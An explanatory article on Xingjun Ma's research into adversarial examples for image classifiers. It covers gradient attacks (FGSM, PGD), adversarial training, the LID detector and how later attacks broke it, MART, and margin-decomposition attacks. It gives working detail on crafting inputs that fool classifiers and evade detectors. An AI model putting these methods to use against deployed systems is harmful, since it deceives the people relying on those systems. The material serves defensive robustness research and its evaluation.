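# Xingjun Ma's research on the adversarial robustness of deep neural networks

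## Adversarial examples and the questions Ma's research addresses

Xingjun Ma is a computer scientist at Fudan University in Shanghai who works on the security of machine-learning models. Much of his research concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly to make a model get them wrong. For example, an altered photograph of a cat can look the same as the original to a person, but an image classifier labels it a dog. Since 2018, Ma and his co-authors have tried to detect such inputs, train networks that resist them, and test whether defences work. More recently, they have applied these methods to large models that handle images and text together.

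Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took photographs that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled correctly, and searched for tiny changes that would make it assign a label they chose. In one set of pictures, AlexNet labelled every altered photograph "ostrich". Random noise is far less effective. When they added noise to handwritten digits until a person could hardly read them, half the digits were still classified correctly. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth of that size reduced accuracy to zero.

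### The perturbation budget

An image classifier might be trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, so the input $x$ is a list of 3,072 numbers. The network $h_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, turns that list into ten logits (raw scores, one for each class), converts the logits into probabilities, and picks the class with the highest probability as the label. Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss $\ell$, which is small when the network assigns a high probability to the correct class $y$.

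The attacker may replace $x$ with any $x'$ that satisfies

$$\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon,$$

which means that no single value may move by more than $\epsilon$. This limit is the perturbation budget. On CIFAR-10 the usual choice is 8/255: if brightness runs from 0 to 255, each of the 3,072 values can go up or down by at most 8. The budget has to be small for the exercise to mean anything. With half the brightness range to play with, an attacker could turn every picture into the same grey square.

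Real attackers aren't bound by a limit of this kind. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call it "highly limited" as a model of real threats, but defend its use. A network that withstands small pixel changes may still be vulnerable to other attacks, but if it can't withstand even those changes, it will almost certainly fail against an attacker with more freedom. The limit is also precise enough for other researchers to refute a claim of robustness.

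In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used only a linear model to explain why such small changes matter. Suppose the score for a class is a weighted sum $w^\top x$ of $d$ input values. The attacker adds $\epsilon$ to each input with a positive weight and subtracts $\epsilon$ from each input with a negative weight. Every change then raises the score, by $\epsilon m d$ in total, where $m$ is the average absolute value of the weights. For a CIFAR-10 image with a budget of $\epsilon = 8/255$, the increase is about $96m$. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If every weight has absolute value $m$, they typically shift the score by $\epsilon m \sqrt{d}$, which is less than $2m$.

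Goodfellow and colleagues argued that common deep network designs are close enough to linear for the same method to work, and in their experiments it did. Theorists are still working out how general the weakness is. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) extends that work to convolutional networks, which long dominated image recognition.

### One step and many steps

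In a real network the gradient of the loss takes over the role of the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues' attack, the fast gradient sign method, is a single step:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \ell(h_\theta(x), y)\big).$$

Ordinary training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights to adjust them and reduce the loss. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels to increase the loss, using its gradient with respect to the pixels. The attack uses only the sign of this gradient, so each pixel value changes by the full $\epsilon$ unless its gradient is exactly zero.

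The trouble with a single step is that the gradient at $x$ may be a poor guide by the time the attack reaches the edge of the budget. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard test, takes smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\Big(x^{k} + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \ell(h_\theta(x^{k}), y)\big)\Big).$$

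The projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ pulls the image back inside the budget. For a per-pixel limit that is just clipping.

This example follows one pixel value through two steps of PGD, with a budget of 8/255 and a step size of 2/255. The pixel's original brightness is 120, so it has to stay between 112 and 128. Mądry and colleagues start PGD from a random point inside the budget, which in this example sets the value to 127.

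- Step one: the gradient for this value is positive, so the attack adds 2 and gets 129. That is 9 away from the original, one too many, and the projection sets the value to 128.
- Step two: the attack recomputes the gradient on the new image, in which the other 3,071 values have moved as well. Suppose the sign has now turned negative. The attack subtracts 2 and gets 126, which is within the budget, so the projection changes nothing.

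The one-step attack, given a positive gradient at 120, would have gone straight to 128 and stopped there.

Attacks fool undefended networks quickly. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) attacked an ordinary classifier for ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, with a budget of 4/255, and PGD typically needed three steps per image. They also observed that when PGD can't find an adversarial example, it often ends up cycling through the same few points on the edge of the budget, much as the value above might alternate between 128 and 126 forever.

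Both formulas require the gradient, so the attacker must know the network's weights. An attack with full knowledge of the model is called a white-box attack. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that much knowledge by default, on the principle from cryptography that a defence shouldn't depend on keeping its workings secret. They also insist on adaptive attacks, which the evaluator designs for the particular defence, because an off-the-shelf attack can fail for reasons that a determined attacker would soon get around.

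An attacker who doesn't have the target network's weights can compute an adversarial example on another network, called the surrogate, and use it against the target. This is known as a transfer attack. Szegedy and colleagues found that some of their adversarial examples also fooled networks with a different number of layers, and even networks trained on none of the same images.

### Training against the attack

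If an attacker can find the worst input near each image, so can the person training the network. Mądry and colleagues put adversarial training as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|x_i' - x_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \ell\big(h_\theta(x_i'), y_i\big).$$

For each training image $x_i$, the inner maximisation finds the input within the budget on which the current network does worst. The outer minimisation fits the weights to those inputs, paired with the correct labels. In practice, training alternates between the two. For each batch of images, the trainer runs PGD against the current network, then updates the weights once on the resulting inputs. The attack has to start afresh on the next batch because the network has changed.

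PGD only approximates the inner maximum, and a bad approximation can ruin the whole procedure. When Mądry and colleagues trained on one-step examples with a large budget, the network learned to handle those particular examples and showed no resistance to PGD. Multi-step training did much better. For CIFAR-10 they used seven steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255, and then attacked the finished network in several ways:

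| Attack | Network used to compute it | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| One step | The target itself | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | The target itself | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | The target itself | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A second copy, also adversarially trained | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A copy with ordinary training | 86.0% |

With ordinary training, the same design reaches 95.2% accuracy on unaltered images, so the defence lowers accuracy on those images by about eight points. The last two rows are transfer attacks, which reduce accuracy less than the white-box attacks do. Their effect depends heavily on the choice of surrogate.

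### Why measured robustness is an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly for every $x'$ within the budget. None of the figures in the table is quite that. An image counts against the network only once somebody has found an $x'$ that breaks it. When an attack fails, either no such $x'$ exists or the attack missed it, and the failure alone can't tell the two apart. The images that survive a given set of attacks therefore include all the truly robust ones and possibly some others:

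$$\text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under any finite set of attacks}.$$

A further attack can either lower the measured robustness or leave it unchanged. Testing every possible image is infeasible because, even with whole-number brightness values, 17 options for each of 3,072 values give around $10^{3780}$ candidates.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran four different attacks on 49 published models and counted an image as broken if any of the four succeeded. Robust accuracy was lower than originally reported in all but one case, and in 13 cases it was lower by more than ten points. A CIFAR-10 model from Mądry's group had one of the smaller drops, from 47.04% to 44.04%.

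Occasionally a proof also gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. For one network that reads handwritten digits, a proof guarantees at least 93.32%, and Croce and Hein's attacks left 93.96%, so the true value is known to within a percentage point. But at the time, provable defences couldn't match adversarial training on CIFAR-10 when large perturbations were allowed. Most claims about robustness in that setting relied on attacks alone, so weak attacks could make a network look more robust than it was.

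### Ma and the four tasks

Ma took his doctorate at the University of Melbourne, stayed for two years as a postdoctoral researcher, and then taught for a year and a half at Deakin University, also in Australia, before moving to Fudan, where he is an associate professor. He remains an honorary fellow at Melbourne. His Fudan course, *COMP737022 : Trustworthy AI*, covers early defences "and their unreliability" before adversarial training, and 30% of the grade comes from a competition in which students attack models.

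Ma has had a stable group of co-authors. James Bailey of Melbourne co-wrote 22 of the 55 papers listed in ML Anthology's bibliography *Ma, Xingjun*. Other regular co-authors are Yisen Wang, who moved to Peking University around 2019; Sarah Erfani and Hanxun Huang of Melbourne; and, from 2020, Yu-Gang Jiang of Fudan. Alongside robustness, Ma has worked with them and others on backdoors (hidden triggers that an attacker plants during training), noisy labels and unlearnable data (images altered so that models learn nothing useful from them). These topics concern training data, whereas adversarial robustness concerns inputs that an attacker alters once the model is in use.

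The work on adversarial examples divides into four tasks, which overlap in time.

Ma's research first addressed detection. A reliable detector would let its owner keep an existing classifier and reject suspicious inputs. In *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2018) tried to recognise adversarial examples by estimating how many dimensions the data fill around a point. They presented the resulting detector as a proof of concept.

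From 2019 to 2021, Ma's research focused mainly on training. *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2019) addressed the weakness in the min-max problem and proposed a measure of how close the inner step comes to a maximum. A 2020 paper, with Wang as first author, separately considered training images that the network misclassifies even before any attack. Three more papers in 2021 examined the activity of a network's internal channels, its architecture, and how a small network can learn robustness from a large one.

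*Imbalanced Gradients*, by Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020), described a way in which tests using PGD overestimate the robustness of some defences without any of the usual warning signs. *Skip Connections Matter*, by Dongxian Wu, Wang, Shu-Tao Xia, Bailey and Ma (2020), showed how to strengthen transfer attacks using skip connections, the shortcuts common in image networks that carry a signal past a block of layers. The extended version, *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"* (2024), was published in a journal in 2026.

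Since 2024, a growing share of Ma's work has been on large models. The main test case is CLIP, a vision-language model that matches images to captions. The group has published defences that adjust CLIP's text prompts without changing its weights, as well as attacks meant to transfer across many versions of CLIP. By 2026 Ma's papers also covered jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse. *Safety at Scale* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2025) surveys this wider field, including the safety of AI agents, and was in its sixth version by April 2026.

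## How to defend a classifier: detecting attacks and training against them

### Detecting attacks by counting dimensions

The detector that Ma and colleagues built in 2018 is based on the geometry of natural images. Natural photographs occupy a tiny part of the 3,072-dimensional space of possible pixel values. From any one photograph, relatively few directions lead to another plausible photograph, so natural images form something like a thin sheet in that space. An attacker can change every pixel value, which will probably move the image off the sheet. The data around the altered image should then seem to fill more dimensions than the data around a natural one.

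Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) estimates that number from distances alone. In $m$ dimensions, the volume of a ball grows as the $m$-th power of its radius. Doubling the radius multiplies the area of a disc by 4 and the volume of a ten-dimensional ball by 1,024. In high dimensions, most of the points within a given distance therefore lie close to the outer edge. The estimate works backwards from how strongly the neighbours crowd towards that edge:

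$$\widehat{\text{LID}}(x) = \frac{k}{\log\dfrac{r_k(x)}{r_1(x)} + \log\dfrac{r_k(x)}{r_2(x)} + \dots + \log\dfrac{r_k(x)}{r_k(x)}}.$$

Here $r_i(x)$ is the distance from $x$ to its $i$-th nearest neighbour, and $r_k(x)$ is the distance to the farthest of the $k$ neighbours.

If four neighbours are at distances 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, the logarithms of the ratios are 0.69, 0.36, 0.11 and 0. Their mean is 0.29, and the estimate is the inverse of that mean, about 3.5. If the farthest neighbour stays at 1.0 but the others are at 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, the mean falls to 0.095 and the estimate rises to about 10.5.

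Building the detector takes four steps:

1. Take images that the classifier labels correctly and divide them into minibatches of 100.
2. Make two altered copies of each minibatch, one by attacking the images and one by adding random noise of the same size. The noisy copies teach the detector that not every disturbance is an attack.
3. Run all three versions through the network. At each layer, measure how far each image's activations lie from those of its nearest neighbours among the 100 normal images, and compute one LID value. With the CIFAR-10 network, this gives 26 values per image, each from 20 neighbours.
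4. Fit a logistic regression, which combines the 26 values into a single score, to separate the attacked images from the normal and noisy ones.

To check a new input, the detector computes the same 26 values against a minibatch of normal training images.

Ma and colleagues reported the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the detector scores a random attacked image higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 50%. The strongest attack they tried was Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner's optimisation-based attack, which has no fixed budget and looks for the smallest change that fools the network. Against it, the detector reached an AUC of 98.94% on CIFAR-10, compared with 93.77% for a combination of two earlier detection measures. One-step examples were harder to detect, with an AUC of 82.38%. A detector trained only on one-step examples still reached 93.32% against the optimisation-based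 attack.

They also tried an adaptive attack, adding a penalty for high LID to the attacker's objective so that the search would favour images that fooled the classifier and had low LID. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, this attack failed every time against the full detector and 95.7% of the time against a version that used a single layer. They concluded that targeting LID didn't make detection any harder.

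### Why the detector failed

That perfect record should have been a warning. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) pointed out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that the optimisation-based attack has no limit on how much it can change the image, so some input must get through. In the extreme case, the attacker could replace the cat with an ordinary photograph of a dog. A failure rate of 100% therefore means that the search got stuck. They attributed this to the nearest neighbours changing as the image changes. The gradient shows how to change the distances to the current neighbours, so following it doesn't reliably lower the LID once other images become the nearest ones.

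Athalye and colleagues did not target the detector in their own attack. By default, the optimisation-based attack produces an image that only just crosses into the wrong class. They instead generated high-confidence examples, for which the wrong class must win by a clear margin. With a perturbation budget of 0.015, slightly under 4/255, these examples reduced the classifier's accuracy to 2%. The detector passed 97% of them as benign, compared with 98% of unaltered test images.

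An obvious reply is to train the detector on high-confidence examples too. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) tried this in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*. They varied the confidence setting, which is the lead in logits that the attack demands for the wrong class, and trained a separate detector for each setting on examples from that same attack and setting. A real defender wouldn't have that advantage. Even so, the share of attacks detected on CIFAR-10 fell steeply:

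| Confidence setting | Attacks detected |
|---|---|
| 0 | 89.17% |
| 10 | 65.35% |
| 20 | 43.18% |
| 30 | 43.31% |
| 40 | 40.38% |

Training one detector on a mixture of all five settings made detection worse. The detector caught fewer than 45% of attacks at every setting, including the low-confidence settings where attacks had been easy to detect.

The detector also missed most transferred examples. On CIFAR-10 it caught less than a quarter of them, but the low rate matters less because the target network still labelled most of those images correctly. The handwritten digits are a clearer test because the strongest transferred examples reduced the target network's accuracy to under 2%. The detector caught about 31% of those examples.

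It is a bit unfair to criticise the original paper because its detector was broken, given its stated aim. Ma and colleagues had written that their main goal was to characterise adversarial examples and that LID wasn't meant as "a pure defense method". They had also explicitly left variations in attack confidence to future work. However, the paper's adaptive test gave readers reason to think of LID as a defence.

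The scientific claim that high LID is a general property of adversarial examples is more doubtful. If it were true, making the attack more confident shouldn't hide the high LID. Athalye and colleagues asked whether high LID might be a by-product of certain attacks, and Lu and colleagues' figures suggest that it is. One plausible explanation is that a low-confidence example sits near the boundary between two classes and has neighbours from both, while a high-confidence example lies deep inside the wrong class, among neighbours that look quite normal.

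### Measuring how well the training attack works

Adversarial training changes the classifier itself, and its success depends on how well PGD solves the inner maximisation. In 2019 Wang and colleagues proposed the first-order stationary condition to measure the quality of PGD's solution.

Suppose PGD has reached the point $x^k$, starting from the original image $x$, and let $g$ be the gradient of the loss at $x^k$. If the loss kept changing at that slope, how much more could the attacker gain without leaving the budget? The answer is

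$$c(x^k) = \max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\langle z-x^k,\; g\rangle,$$

where the angle brackets mean "multiply entry by entry and add up". To solve this, write $z-x^k$ as $(z-x)-(x^k-x)$. Only the first part depends on $z$. The best choice moves every pixel value by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction of its gradient, which gains $\epsilon$ times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. So

$$c(x^k) = \epsilon\|g\|_1 - \langle x^k-x,\; g\rangle.$$

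This is the most that any perturbation could gain at the current slope, minus what the present one already gains.

For an image with two pixel values, let the budget be 8 brightness levels and the gradient be $(0.03, -0.02)$. PGD has so far raised the first value by 8 and lowered the second by 4. The best possible gain is $8 \times 0.05 = 0.40$, and the current perturbation accounts for $8 \times 0.03 + 4 \times 0.02 = 0.32$. The difference, 0.08, is what the attacker would gain by lowering the second value by another 4 levels.

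The measure is zero when the gradient vanishes, or when every pixel value is already at the edge of the budget in the direction its gradient points. It depends only on the local gradient, so a zero doesn't rule out a higher maximum elsewhere in the budget.

The loss is a poor guide to whether PGD could increase it further, because it levels off at very different values for different images. The new measure, $c$, falls towards zero for all of them. Wang and colleagues also trained networks with different PGD step sizes and found almost identical loss distributions at the end of training, although some of the networks were clearly more robust than others. In the more robust ones, the values of $c$ were more concentrated near zero.

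### Weak attacks first, strong attacks later

Wang and colleagues tracked $c$ through training and found that PGD reached near-maximal examples far more easily at epoch 10 of 120 (an epoch is one pass through the training images) than at epochs 60 and 100. They suspected that the network was overfitting to strong attacks too early. To test this, they used the one-step attack for the first 20 epochs and PGD after that. The final network was more robust, and PGD converged better late in training, when over 35% of its examples had a $c$ below 0.1, compared with under 30% in the original run.

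They conjecture that very hard examples at the start of training may keep the network from learning useful features, or may push it into learning needlessly complicated ones. They think strong examples do more for its final robustness late in training, when it has already learned the basic features.

Their dynamic training method makes the change gradual. At epoch $t$, PGD stops working on an image once $c$ falls to the threshold

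$$c_t = \max\!\left(c_{\max} - \frac{t}{T'}\,c_{\max},\; 0\right).$$

For CIFAR-10 they set $c_{\max}=0.5$ and $T'=100$, so the threshold is 0.25 at epoch 50 and zero from epoch 100 on. Once the threshold is zero, PGD has to use all its steps unless it reaches a stationary point first. An earlier "curriculum" method increased the number of PGD steps over time, but the same number of steps can produce a weak example for one image and a strong one for another.

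They compared the methods on WideResNet, a large image network, in the setting Mądry and colleagues used. The last row is for a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack that stays within the budget.

| Attack (2019 results) | Standard adversarial training | Curriculum | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 77.4% | 85.0% |
| One step | 56.1% | 57.2% | 63.5% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% | 46.1% | 48.7% |
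| Carlini–Wagner | 46.8% | 42.3% | 47.3% |

Dynamic training gained 2.9 points against PGD but only half a point against the Carlini–Wagner attack, and it lost 2.3 points on unaltered images. The lowest score in each column is the tightest upper bound on robust accuracy, and by that measure the gain is about 1.5 points.

Wang and colleagues also proved that dynamic training converges, up to an error proportional to the largest $c$ remaining after the attack. The proof assumes that the loss forms a single smooth hill around each image within the budget. They acknowledged that deep networks generally don't satisfy this assumption, so the theorem supports the method but guarantees little about real training runs.

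### Training images that the network already gets wrong

Standard adversarial training treats all images alike. An adversarial example is meant to turn a correct answer into a wrong one, but the model misclassifies some training images even before they are perturbed. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020) examined whether these images should be treated differently.

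They first trained an eight-layer network adversarially on CIFAR-10 until it labelled 87% of the unaltered training images correctly. They set aside the 13% that it got wrong, along with an equally large group that it got right. Then they retrained the network several times, each time changing how it handled one of the two groups:

- Leaving the misclassified images unattacked during training caused a drastic drop in robustness. Doing the same with the correctly classified group hardly mattered.
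- Switching to the weak one-step attack had the opposite pattern. It made almost no difference for the misclassified images and lowered robustness for the others.
- Adding a loss term that penalises differences between the predictions for an image and its attacked copy helped in both cases, but much more for the misclassified images.

For the misclassified images, then, the strength of the attack matters much less than whether training includes attacks on them at all and which loss it minimises on them.

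Their method, misclassification-aware adversarial training (MART), turns the third result into a loss function. With $p_k(x)$ for the probability that the network gives class $k$, and $x'$ for the attacked copy of $x$, the loss for one image is

$$\underbrace{-\log p_y(x') - \log\!\Big(1-\max_{k\ne y}p_k(x')\Big)}_{\text{boosted cross-entropy}} \;+\; \lambda\,\underbrace{\sum_k p_k(x)\log\frac{p_k(x)}{p_k(x')}}_{\text{KL divergence}}\,\big(1-p_y(x)\big).$$

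The first term is the usual classification loss on the attacked copy. The second penalises the wrong class with the highest probability. If the correct class gets a probability of 0.4, the first term is the same however the rest is divided among the wrong classes. The second term is 0.69 when one wrong class gets 0.5, but 0.11 when none gets more than 0.1. Including it trains the network to put a wider gap between the probability of the correct class and that of any wrong class.

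The KL divergence is zero when the network gives the same probabilities for the image and its attacked copy, and it grows as those probabilities become more different. It doesn't involve the correct label, so it only requires the prediction to stay the same under attack. That is a more realistic requirement for an image that the network can't classify correctly even without an attack.

The factor $1-p_y(x)$ weights this demand for each image. An image whose correct class gets $p_y=0.9$ has a weight of 0.1, and one with $p_y=0.2$ has a weight of 0.8. With $\lambda=5$, the value used in the main CIFAR-10 tests, the divergence is multiplied by 0.5 for the first image and by 4 for the second. A binary indicator of misclassification would single out the misclassified images more directly, but it jumps from 0 to 1 and so gives training no gradient to follow.

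Wang, Zou and colleagues compared MART with standard training, the dynamic method and TRADES, a 2019 method from another group that applies the KL term to every image with equal weight. These are their scores for WideResNet-34-10 at the end of training:

| Training method (2020 results) | Unaltered images | PGD, 20 steps | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 87.30% | 49.31% | 48.47% |
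| Dynamic | 84.51% | 51.70% | 49.27% |
| TRADES | 84.22% | 53.16% | 51.12% |
| MART | 84.17% | 57.39% | 54.53% |

The MART paper uses different baselines from the 2019 paper, so the two tables can't be combined. MART beat TRADES by 4.2 points against PGD and 3.4 against the Carlini–Wagner attack, with almost the same accuracy on unaltered images. Removing parts of the loss showed that the weight helped throughout training, while the KL term mainly reduced overfitting near the end.

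They also trained with 500,000 extra unlabelled images, to which a separate network assigned provisional labels. MART then reached 65.04% accuracy against 20-step PGD, compared with 63.10% for RST, a method that uses the TRADES loss. The loss of accuracy on unaltered images was larger here, with MART at 86.30% and RST at 89.70%.

### The shape of the network and the choice of teacher

A network's architecture also affects its robustness. *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) compared 125 adversarially trained versions of WideResNet with different depths in their three stages. The five most robust all had a shortened last stage, and the best had half the parameters of the standard design, which ranked 45th. Narrowing the last stage, a similar change, typically raised robustness by one to three points in several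 kinds of network, and *RobArch* (2023) later found that a much shallower last stage also helped in four-stage networks. The 2021 experiments also slightly weakened the case for MART, which scored 51.21% on the larger WideResNet-34-12 under AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's ensemble of four attacks, while TRADES scored 51.83%.

Small networks gain less from adversarial training than large ones. In *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation*, Zi, Zhao and colleagues (2021) tried to make them more robust through distillation, in which a small "student" network learns from a large "teacher". They replaced the correct labels entirely with the probabilities that a robust teacher assigned to the unaltered images. A ResNet-18 student reached 51.49% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 49.23% for TRADES. Beyond a certain size, however, larger teachers made the student less robust.

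Lee and Chung (2026) offer an explanation in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*. They trained 60 robust ResNet-18 networks, using six methods with ten random seeds each, and found 5,217 CIFAR-10 training images that all 60 misclassified. The number was 1,559 for a larger WideResNet, so the difficulty depends on the network as well as the image. A large teacher may label such an image confidently by using features that the student can't represent. The student can then match that confidence only by memorising noise specific to that image, which attackers can exploit. Lee and Chung proved that this happens in a simplified two-layer network that can't represent one of the useful features.

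Their experiments with real images fit the theory. A student trained with Zi and colleagues' method scored 38.40% under AutoAttack when its teacher was confident on the hard images, and 49.86% when its teacher was uncertain about them. Across a range of published models, the teacher's robustness was negatively correlated with the student's. The teacher's uncertainty on the hard images predicted the student's robustness much better. A single adversarially trained network is enough to identify those images approximately before distillation begins.

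## How to test a defence: stronger attacks and attacks that transfer

MART was clearly more robust than TRADES against PGD in 2020, but slightly less robust against AutoAttack a year later. The two tests used different networks, but the reversal suggests that PGD had overestimated MART's robustness. PGD can overestimate a defence's robustness for several reasons, and Ma's group identified one that the standard checks miss.

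### When one half of the loss drowns out the other

PGD needs a loss to increase. A common choice is the margin loss,

$$\ell_{\text{margin}} = z_{\max} - z_y,$$

where $z_y$ is the logit of the correct class and $z_{\max}$ is the highest logit of any wrong class. The attack has succeeded once the margin is positive. The gradient is the sum of two terms. One raises the wrong class's logit and the other lowers the correct class's logit. Ma and colleagues call the gradients imbalanced when one term is so much larger that it sets the direction alone, and the direction is a poor one.

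Suppose that, for a single pixel value, the gradient of $-z_y$ is +0.9 per brightness level and the gradient of $z_{\max}$ is −0.1. The sum is +0.8, so the attack makes the pixel brighter. But these slopes may change as the pixel gets brighter. Suppose the correct class starts with a lead of 2.0, and its logit falls by 0.9 over the first level and then stays flat, while the wrong class's logit keeps falling by 0.1 per level. The lead shrinks to 1.2 after one level and then grows again, so the attack moves back and forth around that point and fails.

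Darkening the pixel by one level raises the correct logit by 0.9 and the wrong one by only 0.1, so the correct class's lead widens to 2.8. If the correct logit then levels off and the wrong one climbs by 0.6 per level, the wrong class is ahead by 1.4 after eight levels in total. PGD never gets there because the first level of darkening widens the lead. An attack on the wrong logit alone, $z_{\max}$, would get there. The gradient of $z_{\max}$ is only −0.1, but PGD uses just the sign of the gradient, so even a weak gradient produces full-sized steps.

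The later slopes in this example are hypothetical, but Ma and colleagues found the same pattern in a real defended network. The margin was flat in the direction of the gradient of $-z_y$ and rose steeply in the opposite direction.

Their margin decomposition (MD) attack increases the two terms separately before combining them. Each run has 100 steps. For the first 20, the attack increases only $z_{\max}$ or only $-z_y$, alternating between runs. For the other 80, it increases the full margin, starting where the first stage ended. In both stages, the step size starts at twice the budget, enough to cross the whole permitted range, and shrinks towards zero. In Ma and colleagues' 2020 preprint, MD broke 45.18% of test images on one defence, but only 43.17% with the stages swapped.

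Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had listed warning signs of defences that hide useful gradients, and Ma and colleagues checked four imbalanced defences for them. They found none:

- PGD did better than the one-step attack.
- PGD with an unlimited budget broke every image.
- Transferred examples did worse than direct attacks.
- For 1,000 images that had survived PGD, they tried 100,000 random perturbations each and found no adversarial example.

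Even with 100 restarts of 400 steps each, PGD left one defence with 70.70% accuracy on a sample of images, whereas MD reduced its accuracy to 45.07% on the full test set.

### What the re-tests found

The journal version of the paper covers 24 defences, 20 for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet. On 11 of them, MD lowered measured robustness by more than one point compared with the best of the other single attacks. The largest drop was 4.4 points. Compared with PGD alone, some of the drops were enormous:

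| CIFAR-10 defence | PGD | MD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 73.05% | 45.07% | 36.46% |
| Feature scattering | 69.35% | 42.16% | 36.65% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 61.20% | 39.39% | 36.61% |
| Sensible adversarial training | 60.61% | 39.91% | 34.19% |
| MART | 55.84% | 51.50% | 50.94% |
| TRADES | 54.98% | 52.74% | 52.54% |
| Standard adversarial training | 45.32% | 44.70% | 44.45% |

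The four defences that score highest under PGD score lowest under AutoAttack, below even standard adversarial training. MART leads TRADES by 0.9 points under PGD but trails it by 1.6 under AutoAttack. The MART paper's lowest score for a similar network was 54.53%, against the Carlini–Wagner attack. MART's score under AutoAttack is 3.6 points lower, although the network that Ma and colleagues tested was also slightly less accurate on unaltered images.

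AutoAttack revealed these overestimates without MD, and often reduced robust accuracy well below what MD did. When Ma and colleagues added MD to their own ensemble, the scores were at most 0.4 points lower than AutoAttack's. MD is therefore most useful for explaining why PGD fails, and as a strong single attack. MD alone does sometimes beat AutoAttack. An adversarially trained vision transformer for ImageNet had 41.78% robust accuracy on the public leaderboard, and MD reduced that to 40.26%.

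One cause of imbalance is label smoothing, a training technique that replaces a label of "100% cat" with one that gives every other class a small, equal share. This trains the network to give all the wrong classes similar logits, whatever the image. Those logits then change little when the pixels change, so $-z_y$ dominates the gradient. Ma and colleagues tested this on a network trained with label smoothing but without adversarial training. Its robust accuracy appeared to be 7.87% under PGD but was 0.06% under MD. Three of the four inflated defences in the table use label smoothing.

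They also defined a gradient imbalance ratio. To compute it, they take only the pixel values where the two terms pull in opposite directions and split them into two groups by which term is larger. They then add up the size of the net gradient in each group and divide the larger total by the smaller. A high ratio is a reason to run MD, but the ratio can't be used to rank defences. MART, for example, has a higher ratio than sensible adversarial training but is about 12 points more robust under MD.

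### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to work without being tuned for each new defence. Two of its four attacks are versions of Auto-PGD, which adjusts its own step size. Auto-PGD starts with a step size of twice the perturbation budget. At set checkpoints, if fewer than 75% of recent steps increased the loss or the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far.

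The two versions use different losses. One uses the ordinary classification loss, which has a weakness. Multiplying every logit by 1,000 leaves all the labels unchanged, but it pushes the top class's probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. Croce and Hein found a published defence on which PGD was ineffective for this reason, and simply dividing the logits by a constant gave a much more accurate result. The other version of Auto-PGD therefore uses the difference of logits ratio,

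$$\text{DLR} = \frac{z_{\max} - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

which is the margin divided by the gap between the highest logit, $z_{(1)}$, and the third-highest, $z_{(3)}$. If the correct class has a logit of 5 and the next two have 3 and 1, the ratio is −2/4 = −0.5. Multiplying all three by 1,000 still gives −0.5. AutoAttack uses a targeted variant, which tries up to nine wrong classes in turn.

The remaining two attacks are the fast adaptive boundary attack and Square Attack. The first looks for the smallest change that alters the label. It may go outside the budget while searching, which Ma and colleagues found also helps against imbalanced gradients. Square Attack uses no gradients, so a defence can't stop it by hiding them. It makes random changes and keeps the ones that help, with up to 5,000 queries per image.

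*RobustBench* is a public leaderboard that scores defences with AutoAttack. People may build defences that beat this fixed test but fail against other attacks, so the maintainers also welcome results from adaptive attacks, especially where AutoAttack's output suggests that it has overestimated a defence's robustness.

Bunzel (2026) reported in *VanillaBench* that, as of July 2026, the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255 was 75.28%. The model, MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16, labels 93.6% of unaltered images correctly. The 98 models in this category had an average robust accuracy of 53.44%, and the newest dated from 2024. The 41 models with a published score for exactly the same architecture under ordinary training were, on average, 7.9 points less accurate on unaltered images than the ordinarily trained versions.

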